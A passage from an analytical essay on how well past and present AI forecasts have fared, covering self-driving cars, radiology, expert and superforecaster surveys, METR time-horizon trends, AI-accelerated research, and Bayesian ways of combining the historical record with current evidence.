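Companies' forecasts about self-driving cars were too optimistic. In August 2016 Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, promised that cars without steering wheels or pedals would carry paying passengers by 2021. A month later John Zimmer, a founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In October 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

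None of this happened on time. Ford stopped funding the company that was developing its self-driving system in 2022. General Motors gave up on its Cruise robotaxis in 2024, a year after one dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in 2020, and by early 2026 it was giving roughly 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. That is still a small part of the market. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. Waymo was then giving about 150,000 rides a week, so unless the whole market has shrunk, its share in early 2026 was below 1%. Zimmer had expected driverless cars to provide more than half of Lyft's rides by 2021.

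Experts still expect driverless ride-hailing to grow fast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polls regularly. Its median expert expected driverless cars to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 20% in 2030. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the project, expected only 2.2% in 2027 but 17.3% in 2030. Both of his figures match a share that starts at 0.27% and doubles every year. He thought the experts had paid too little attention to factories and to the need to satisfy regulators city by city. He compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly.

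In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks and later won a Nobel Prize for it, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, would outperform radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten.

The ten years have now passed, and hospitals are short of radiologists. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, up 55% since 2016. American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology that year. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

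Hinton's defence is partly fair, because in 2016 he combined a forecast about machines with advice about jobs. Programs can match specialists at spotting particular abnormalities in a standard set of images, and American regulators have cleared hundreds of them for use. But most of these programs look for only one or a few conditions, and they often do worse at a hospital whose scanners and patients differ from those in their training data. Radiologists also advise other doctors, decide which scan a patient needs and take legal responsibility for the report. So even a correct forecast about reading images would have been a poor reason to stop training radiologists, and the profession now can't fill its posts.

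### Is ability underestimated and use overestimated?

These cases suggest that people underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how quickly anyone will use it. But people remember the stories about cars and radiologists because the forecasts failed, and the two errors came from different kinds of forecaster. Experts and paid forecasters guessed too low on the benchmarks, whereas the promises about cars came from executives with something to sell. AI researchers whom Katja Grace surveyed in 2016 were much more cautious about driving, giving a median date of about 2027 for AI to outperform human truck drivers.

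A fairer test needs many questions chosen before anyone knew the answers. Open Philanthropy paid for such a set on Metaculus, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of research papers. They also overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but by so little that it could have been chance. Across all the questions, Prieto found no bias in either direction.

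The tournament supports the claim about ability but provides little evidence about use, even though its results seem at first to fit the pattern. The number of papers in a field is a poor measure of how much people use AI, and Prieto points out that it may depend on when conferences set their deadlines. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. The economic questions came closest to measuring use, and they showed the weakest effect. The forecasters' skill was also modest. About 70% of their predictions beat a guess that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely, but their average score was far below Metaculus's usual standard.

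Grace's surveys provide a longer record. In 2016 she asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six were late. AI could transcribe speech and write simple programs sooner than the researchers expected, but it could not yet fold laundry as well as people or beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds. The researchers correctly forecast that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023. All 32 milestones were about ability, so by this record experts did not underestimate ability.

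When Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, the forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had already happened by the time of the survey. A program had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the median forecast was that AI would not play well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. Three months after the survey, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Alexander's graders judged that it met five more of the milestones. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

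Alexander suspects that many survey respondents say "about six years" for any task that sounds hard but not hopeless, rather than forecasting a date. They would then give the same answer in 2016 and 2022, and in 2016 it happened to be right. Between the two surveys, the median forecast for a milestone slipped by three years. It would not have moved if respondents had held to a date, and would have slipped by six years if they had always named the same wait. This is a milder form of the joke that AI is always twenty years away, and it led to forecasts that were too late. The same habit can make people too optimistic when progress is slow and too pessimistic when it speeds up.

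A more recent survey contradicts the pattern more directly. At the start of 2025, a website called AI Digest asked 421 people, many of them early in careers in AI, to forecast that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
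| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

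These forecasters were close to right about AI's abilities, except in cybersecurity. Their largest error was on revenue, a measure of use, which they underestimated. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But even someone who started from the true figure of about $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple would have forecast only about $19 billion, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

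Most of the 421 forecasters were followers of AI Digest, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Even this very enthusiastic group underestimated AI companies' revenue.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting who came third in that survey, made ten predictions for 2026. For each of five kinds of task, she named an easier feat that she thought about 80% likely by the end of the year and a harder one about 20% likely. She scored them in August, with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics. Several systems had perfect scores at that summer's Olympiad, and AI had found results good enough for a leading journal, though perhaps not written them up well enough to be published there. She could not tell whether AI could yet organise a child's birthday party, and it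 was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

Some uses of AI spread much faster than others. A company can sell a chatbot to a million people in a week because they already own the phones and computers it runs on. A robotaxi firm has to build cars, map streets and persuade regulators, and a hospital has to decide who is liable for a missed tumour. People have often been too optimistic about these slower uses, although the evidence is a handful of famous promises and two questions about climate technology. Even enthusiasts were too cautious about software that customers can buy online, according to the best recent evidence. Forecasts of AI's abilities were mostly too low in the early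 2020s, and some forecasters have since caught up.

### A prize problem

In August and September 2025, the LEAP panel considered a harder mathematical goal, solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced these seven problems in 2000 and offers a million dollars for the solution of each. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) puts the experts' median probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

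Many people with low forecasts took an outside view. They pointed out that only one of the problems had been solved in 25 years, and that some had been open for more than a century. People with high forecasts mostly ignored the base rate or said AI had changed it. They often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was a year or a year and a half from solving one of the problems.

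On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. A computer had checked every step. The base rate had become a poor guide, as it had for the open conjectures that AI Impacts counted.

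The experts' 10% for 2027 may still score well. The question requires the Clay Institute to recognise the solution, and the institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Mayland had read the rules and gave only 2% for 2027, but he gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires an AI to work independently. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude's approach, so his proof may not count there. Someone who foresaw exactly what AI would achieve in 2026 could still have lost points on one of these questions by overlooking its criteria.

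### How the dates for AGI have moved

Researchers' median date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2019. Grace's 2016 survey gave 2061, which Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, recalculated as 2058 using their own method. Their 2019 survey gave 2060, though for a slightly easier goal, doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. They also resurveyed 49 of the people who had answered in 2016. As a group, these people had moved their date from 2062 to 2076, but with so few of them this could have been chance.

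Stable dates can give a false impression of knowledge. Between the same two surveys, the researchers' median date for an AI-written novel on the *New York Times* bestseller list moved from 2059 to 2034. A change that large for one hard task should have moved the date for all tasks together at least a little, unless people answered the larger question without thinking about the smaller ones. The 2016 median dates for HLMI and the full automation of labor also suggest that people didn't think their answers through. They were 77 years apart, although Grace had meant the questions as two ways of asking nearly the same thing.

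*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. The median for full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but the later survey also drew on researchers from more conferences and journals, so some of the change may reflect who was surveyed rather than people changing their minds.

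Metaculus users have changed their forecasts even more. In 2020, their median date for AGI was about fifty years away. By February 2026 it was 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, two years later than their forecast in early 2025. Their definition of AGI requires some skill with robots, so it may be harder to meet than one limited to office work.

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have also shifted back and forth. The scenario came out in April 2025, and readers often took its title as a firm prediction. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, says that its pace was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By the time it appeared, that median had slipped to 2028. Lifland adds that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but that working through the details is still useful.

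Both men moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. They now forecast when AI will become what they call an automated coder, meaning that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They have since estimated that AI is progressing at about 70 to 90% of the speed in their scenario.

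A forecaster who never moved a date in a year of surprising results would be ignoring evidence, though critics sometimes treat revisions as a sign that the forecasts are worthless. A date that keeps slipping by a year for every year that passes, as Good's did in the 1960s, is more worrying, and the *AI 2027* dates have not done that so far. Still, when a median moves by more than a year within three months, the exact year is not reliable.

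LEAP's experts and superforecasters have changed their views more slowly. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's eighth LEAP survey repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI would matter by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of those who answered both times changed their answer by less than a point.

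Experts may still be underestimating near-term progress. The median expert surveyed expected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks up to 3.4 hours long with 80% success, on METR's measure. The Mythos preview came close to that before the survey closed.

Superforecasters seem to consider AGI much more likely by mid-century than they did in 2022. In that year's persuasion tournament, they gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. The figures LEAP's superforecasters gave in 2026 imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. The definitions of AGI and the people forecasting were different, so the true shift could be smaller.

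So far, the people with the best short-range forecasting records don't agree about AGI, so others can't simply adopt their dates. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate about the year ahead. In the persuasion tournament, accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six months to two years away, so that researchers can find out which early signs predict later ones. Another question in the persuasion tournament was whether Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and the AI experts, of whom only five answered, gave it 9%.

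## When should present reasons outweigh the record?

A reader who can't simply adopt the best forecaster's date can still judge the reasons forecasters give. But Simon also had reasons in 1957, and working programs to support them. A reader today needs some way to tell whether the present reasons are better than his, beyond finding them convincing.

### What a good reason looks like

Leo Szilard had good reason to disregard the record on atomic power, because he could explain how neutrons would get past the obstacle that had stopped everyone else. A reason to expect AGI should likewise rest on a mechanism, a known cause that would produce it. An impressive demonstration counts only if someone can explain why its method should keep working.

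To outweigh the record, a present reason should also be one that the people who failed before didn't have. Physicists had discovered the neutron only a year before Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, so their earlier failures were weak evidence against it. But Moravec was already relying on computers getting faster decades ago, so that trend can't explain why a forecast made now should turn out better than his.

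A good reason should have led to risky short-term predictions that came true. A prediction is risky if it would probably have failed had the reason been wrong. "AI will improve next year" isn't risky, since most sceptics expect that too.

People who rely on a present reason should be able to list what remains to be done and measure progress on it. Even a reason that passes this test can leave the date very uncertain. Szilard knew he still had to find an element that could sustain a chain reaction, but the first reactor was nine years away.

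In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala proposed another test, the counterfactual resiliency check, for forecasts that continue a pattern without explaining it. The forecaster imagines that history had gone slightly differently, changing only things that the model ignores, and asks whether the model would still have held. Their main example is Hanson's forecast of a new mode of economic growth, which depends on the dates of earlier transitions. Suppose a historian believes that the industrial revolution depended on Protestantism, and that Protestantism was a fluke of Martin Luther's life. If so, industry would have come at some other time without Luther, and Hanson's pattern would disappear. Anyone who accepts the pattern therefore has to believe either that Protestantism was inevitable or that industry didn't depend on it.

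The check reveals an assumption that Hanson never stated, though it doesn't prove him wrong. When Armstrong worked through the exercise at length, Hanson's model conflicted with many plausible views of history. Moore's law fit those views much better, since it seemed to need little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe.

### Simon's reasons in 1957

Simon could point to a mechanism, because his programs used rules of thumb to search for solutions. One of them, the Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. His reason was also new, but only because hardly anyone had made such forecasts before.

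He did badly on the other tests. His earliest date was ten years away, so neither he nor his audience could find out sooner that he was going wrong. He didn't list what a program that played decent checkers would still need to win the world chess title, and he had no way to measure how far his programs had progressed toward that goal.

Simon's forecast also depended on which problem his team had tried first. If they had started with recognising faces or translating Russian, they would have had almost nothing to show by 1957, although human-level AI would have been just as hard to build. Their early success was good evidence that computers could do logic, but he treated it as evidence about thinking in general.

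### Scaling

One present reason to expect AGI is that AI systems have improved in a regular way as they have grown larger. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan measured how a language model's error in predicting text falls as its developers use more computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power cut the error by about 11%, and this held over a more than millionfold range. Researchers call such regularities *scaling laws*.

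Simon had nothing like this, and it has led to at least one very risky prediction that came true. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI's researchers predicted its final error from smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

Scaling laws are less help in judging what remains to be done. They predict a model's error on text, but nobody knows what error would amount to AGI, or whether any would. Progress also depends on someone paying for the next tenfold increase in computing power. If investors had lost interest in 2022, the same scaling laws would have held, but developers would have advanced much more slowly. Sarma and colleagues rate growth in computing power as a signal of high robustness, the continuation of scaling laws as medium, because a change of method could break them, and forecasts of a specific year as low.

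### METR's time horizons

METR's measurements come closer to what people care about, because they concern finished tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate this, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to how long the task takes a person.

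In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In the latest results, the doubling time is about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

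People who extended the trend in 2025 made risky predictions, since a plateau would have refuted them. The trend's seven-month doubling time implied a horizon of about seven hours by November 2026. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the horizon may have been doubling every four months in 2024. That pace implied about 32 hours by the same date. The result was much closer to the faster forecast.

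Ajeya Cotra made a forecast of this kind in January 2026. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a range of about 15 to 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called it much too conservative because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached about 12 hours. But METR's November figure is close to her original median. Although the comparison is loose, because METR had changed the tasks by then, it suggests that she abandoned her forecast too quickly. The 12-hour estimate also had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours.

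The horizons are this uncertain because METR has few long tasks and rarely has measured human times for them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that people had been timed completing only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR estimated the times for the rest.

When METR revised its tasks, it in effect ran a small version of Armstrong and Sotala's check, by showing how a different choice of tasks would have changed the trend. The trend persisted but became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

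*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), then varied the human times and similarly found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could still make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. However, METR may have recruited stronger people for harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well.

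Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 look less impressive, but it doesn't explain the growth since then, because the best models had already passed thirty minutes by early 2025.

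The trend is real, at least for this kind of task, but it's hard to say what task length would correspond to AGI. If AGI required tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, AI would reach that length in the autumn of 2028 with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and in the middle of 2030 with one of seven months. But nobody has shown that a year is the right length, and there may be no right length. Over a year's work, people notice that a task was the wrong one, learn from colleagues and change the plan, rather than completing one very long task with a checkable answer.

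### AI doing AI research

I. J. Good suggested in 1959 that an intelligent machine could design a better one. Earlier forecasters therefore had this idea, but only now can anyone try to measure it.

In the autumn of 2026 METR, which had unusually deep access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI's own work accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones.

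Several forecasters moved their dates within days. Daniel Kokotajlo had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, meaning roughly that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo and his colleagues now all expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work. Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

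This is the strongest of the present reasons as a mechanism, because it explains why progress might speed up when other trends would slow down. But the evidence for it is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, on which the forecast of runaway progress depends. The public part of the case relies heavily on an index of benchmark scores, so it shares any weakness in benchmarks.

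This also wasn't a risky prediction that came true. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, another well-informed forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Their surprise is a reason to move their dates earlier, but also to doubt that anyone understands the process well enough to predict what it will do in 2027.

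### The monkey and the moon

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation who became its critic, warned against treating a successful first step as proof that later steps will be similar. Hubert Dreyfus took up this warning and gave the name *first-step fallacy* to the belief that AI lies at the end of a continuous path, so that any improvement in a program counts as progress toward it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

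The monkey's height really does increase, and a graph of it would show good progress until the monkey reached the top of the tree. METR's curve could likewise show real progress that has a limit.

If it is, progress should be fast on tasks that suit current methods and slow elsewhere. There is some sign of this in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which found its clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer automatically. Developers use these automatic checks in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. That is difficult when nobody can quickly judge an answer, as with choosing a research direction.

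METR added some tasks of that sort in November. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In a 2025 comparison of domains, METR found that models had far shorter horizons when operating a computer by sight than when writing software, and that self-driving was improving more slowly than either.

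However, METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, and today's systems are more general than Simon's. In the 1950s each success needed its own program, so a good checkers program was no help with proving theorems. One model now writes software, proves theorems, translates and answers medical questions. This breadth makes recent progress slightly better evidence that general AI is achievable than the early successes were.

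Doubters can answer that all these skills depend on the same combination of human text and automatic checking, so progress in them may stop at the same time. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will have used the whole stock of high-quality public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. They also describe a stronger objection, that current systems may be unable to invent whatever would replace them, so progress would have to wait for people to do it.

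Armstrong and Sotala drew a related distinction in 2012 between *grind* and *insight*. People can predict grind, which is work that can be completed with enough money and labour, fairly well, but they can hardly predict insight, which requires an idea that nobody has had yet. They argued that a forecast based on grind is worth accepting only if the forecaster has shown that AI needs nothing else, and that people who base AI forecasts on computing power usually skip this step.

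Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproven in 2012. Levent Alpöge has since found a proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in November 2026. This is good evidence against the claim that AI can't contribute to deep insights. It's weaker evidence that AI can supply the insights needed to build AGI, because Alpöge guided the approach and because a computer can check a proof far more easily than anyone can test a new design for an AI system.

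### Benchmarks and real work

Doubters also say that benchmarks are easier than real jobs, and they can now cite data from inside the AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the horizons that forecasters infer from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. For 80% success, he put the benchmark-based horizon at 26.7 hours in September. That was 177 times Google's figure for real tasks and 133 times OpenAI's, which was therefore about 12 minutes.

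The comparison exaggerates the gap, because METR didn't measure the 26.7 hours; Naam reconstructed it from scores on a general index of AI ability. METR's own November figure is about as long, but it is for 50% success, and horizons for 80% success are much shorter. The Mythos preview managed about three hours at 80% in the spring, which is still fifteen times as long as 12 minutes. Some real requests may also be impossible for anyone to fulfil, and Anthropic may be ahead of both companies. Naam considers these objections but keeps his conclusion.

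A large gap would remain after any reasonable correction, and it fits earlier findings. Sarma and colleagues describe an early 2025 trial in which METR had experienced programmers do some of their usual work with AI tools and some without. They were 19% slower with the tools but believed they had been 20% faster. A later METR trial found programmers 4 to 20% faster with the tools, and METR thought this was an underestimate because people who expected the most from AI were less willing to take part. So the tools have improved, but the programmers' earlier mistake is a reason to be wary of surveys in which staff report how much AI speeds them up.

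A gap between benchmarks and work doesn't show that AGI is distant. If both horizons double at the same rate, a fifteenfold gap equals about four doublings, or 14 months at the present pace. The gap matters much more if it is widening, as Naam says it is. He bases that on a few months of figures from OpenAI, so another year of such data would be more informative than most arguments on either side.

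### A sceptic who keeps score

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to direct MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, published a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on January 1, 2018, with dates attached. He has marked them in public every New Year since and plans to continue until 2050. Few forecasters on any side have done this. He usually complains that people see a demonstration and forget how long it takes to make something reliable, cheap and widespread.

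The scorecard supports caution about deployment. Brooks expected driverless cars to spread slowly, city by city, while executives were promising them within a few years, and his forecast was much more accurate. He also predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and that researchers had already published papers on it. Brooks counts large language models, whose key design dates from 2017, as fulfilling this prediction. That is fair, although he had written of something "beyond deep learning", and language models are deep learning.

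Many of Brooks's predictions have the form "no earlier than" some year. This gives him an advantage, because such a prediction can fail only if something arrives early, so a person who always names distant years will seldom be wrong. But one prediction did fail this way, which should worry a sceptic. Brooks said that before 2032 no American city would have a driverless taxi service that picked people up and dropped them off wherever they liked, even in a limited area. Waymo opened one to everybody in San Francisco in 2024. Whether it counts as "driverless" is arguable, since Waymo's staff can remotely advise a car that runs into difficulty, but passengers have been riding with nobody at the wheel.

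His record is therefore a reason to add years between an invention and its general use, but it has less bearing on when AI will first be able to do something.

### Is AGI a sensible thing to forecast?

Some researchers think the whole exercise is misguided. Sarma and colleagues report the objection that AI's abilities are too "jagged" for any single quantity to measure progress towards AGI. A system may write expert software but fail at simple physical reasoning, and one that beats people in 80% of fields could be close to AGI or far from it, depending on the other 20%. A related objection, drawing on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, is that people in a young field may not yet agree on what counts as evidence, in which case more data won't settle their disputes until someone frames the question better.

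Sarma and colleagues answer that AGI remains a coherent target if it means doing every task at least as well as a human expert, even if AI progresses unevenly towards it. That seems right, but the concession about the last 20% means that someone can know exactly what AGI is and still be unable to say how far AI has come, which is what Simon misjudged.

Language models drafted most of that review, so it is worth checking against its sources. It quotes Armstrong and Sotala's finding that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". The quotation is accurate, but the review omits Grace's correction of the comparison with non-experts. The review also reports that two models scored about 85% and 70% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, but later lists it among the tests on which models remain well below expert level. Neither slip affects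 the objections above, which a reader can judge without trusting any citation.

### Record and reasons in one calculation

A reader can use Bayes' rule to combine the record with the present evidence. For someone who knows about the years of failure but nothing about what AI can do, Davidson's formula gives a 2.6% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. This estimate is a suitable starting point because it doesn't already include the present evidence.

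Purely for illustration, suppose there is an 80% chance that we would already have evidence as strong as today's if AGI is going to arrive by 2036, and a 4% chance if it isn't. The first figure is below 100% because AGI might come suddenly from an unexpected direction. The likelihood ratio is 80/4, or 20, so the odds of 2.6 to 97.4 become 52 to 97.4, a probability of about 35%.

Now suppose that equally convincing evidence turns up 16% of the time when AGI is far away. The ratio falls to 5 and the probability to about 12%. The table adds a third case, and a column for a reader who prefers the higher starting point of 5.6%, which comes from a first-trial probability of 1/100:

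| Chance of such evidence if AGI does not come by 2036 | Likelihood ratio | Result from 2.6% | Result from 5.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20 | 35% | 54% |
| 16% | 5 | 12% | 23% |
| 40% | 2 | 5% | 11% |

Failed forecasts are mainly useful for the first column, because they show how often people have had convincing reasons when AGI was far away. They already had a small effect on the starting point, since they come from the same years without AGI.

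How often that was depends on which tests a reason must pass to count as equally convincing. If it's enough that capable people were impressed, then 1957 counts as a false alarm, perhaps other periods do too, and 40% may not be too high. If a reason has to include measured trends and risky predictions that came true, Simon's doesn't qualify, and it's hard to think of any past reason that does.

Even a record with no false alarms wouldn't justify 4%, though. If each of the seven decades since 1956 counts as one chance for a false alarm, and none produced evidence as good as today's, Laplace's rule gives 1/9, or 11%, for the chance of a false alarm in such a decade. The ratio is then about 7 and the result about 16%. Counting 1957 as one false alarm raises the 11% to 22% and lowers the result to about 9%. Decades are an arbitrary unit, but seven of them are too few to support a figure below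 11%, so the case for a lower one has to rest on what AI systems can do and how they work.

Near misses also raise the values in the first column. If AGI arrives in 2040, it will have missed the deadline, but 2026 would probably look much as it does now. The formula gives about a 3.5% chance that AGI arrives between 2037 and 2050. If today's evidence would appear in half of those cases, they contribute nearly two percentage points, almost half of the 4%.

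The evidence from scaling, time horizons and AI's contribution to research all comes from the same few systems, built by the same few companies during the same surge of investment, so if one of the three is misleading, the others probably are too. Giving each a ratio of 20 and multiplying them would therefore be a mistake, because the result, a ratio of 8,000, would imply near certainty.

For comparison, moving from the formula's 3.4% for 2039 to the expert panel's roughly 20% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 7. The experts answered before the summer's mathematical results and METR's findings in November.

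### Using several models at once

Relying on a single calculation means putting a lot of trust in one model. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser suggested *model combination and adjustment* to avoid this. A forecaster makes separate estimates from several models, such as different reference classes, a measured trend and a causal account, then combines them, giving more weight to the models that deserve more trust. Finally, the forecaster adjusts the result for anything important that all the models left out.

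Muehlhauser deliberately wrote "combination" instead of "averaging". Standard Bayesian model averaging assumes that exactly one model is correct, and as data accumulate, nearly all the weight moves to the model that fits best. If none of the models is correct, the result can be near certainty about a wrong one. Methods that allow for a mixture of models have done better in practical tests.

Computer chips show why a forecaster needs both trends and mechanisms. For decades each generation of processors ran at a higher clock speed, and extending that trend gave very good forecasts until about 2004, when the trend broke. Engineers had known since 1974 that transistors leak a little current when switched off, and that the leak doesn't shrink along with the transistor. By 2001 the industry's official roadmap warned that the industry might hit a "Red Brick Wall" as early as 2003. But engineers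 didn't adjust their targets to account for the leak, and the same roadmaps went on listing much higher clock speeds until 2007.

Suppose a reader estimates the chance of AGI by 2039 by combining three forecasts, using weights invented for this example. The reader puts 20% of the weight on the formula, which gives 3.4%; 50% on the expert panel, which gives 20%; and 30% on a forecast from current trends, which gives 80%. The combined estimate is 35%. Another reader, who trusts trends less and moves 20 points of weight from them to the formula, gets 19%. The two readers accept the same three forecasts and differ only in how much they trust each, so it helps to publish the separate forecasts next to the combined one. The trends also count twice, because the experts on the panel have already seen them.

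The last step is to adjust a forecast for its assumptions. Lifland and colleagues, for example, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. To predict what will actually happen, a reader has to lower the forecast to allow for new laws, a collapse in funding or a decision by AI companies to stop.

### What the costs of error change

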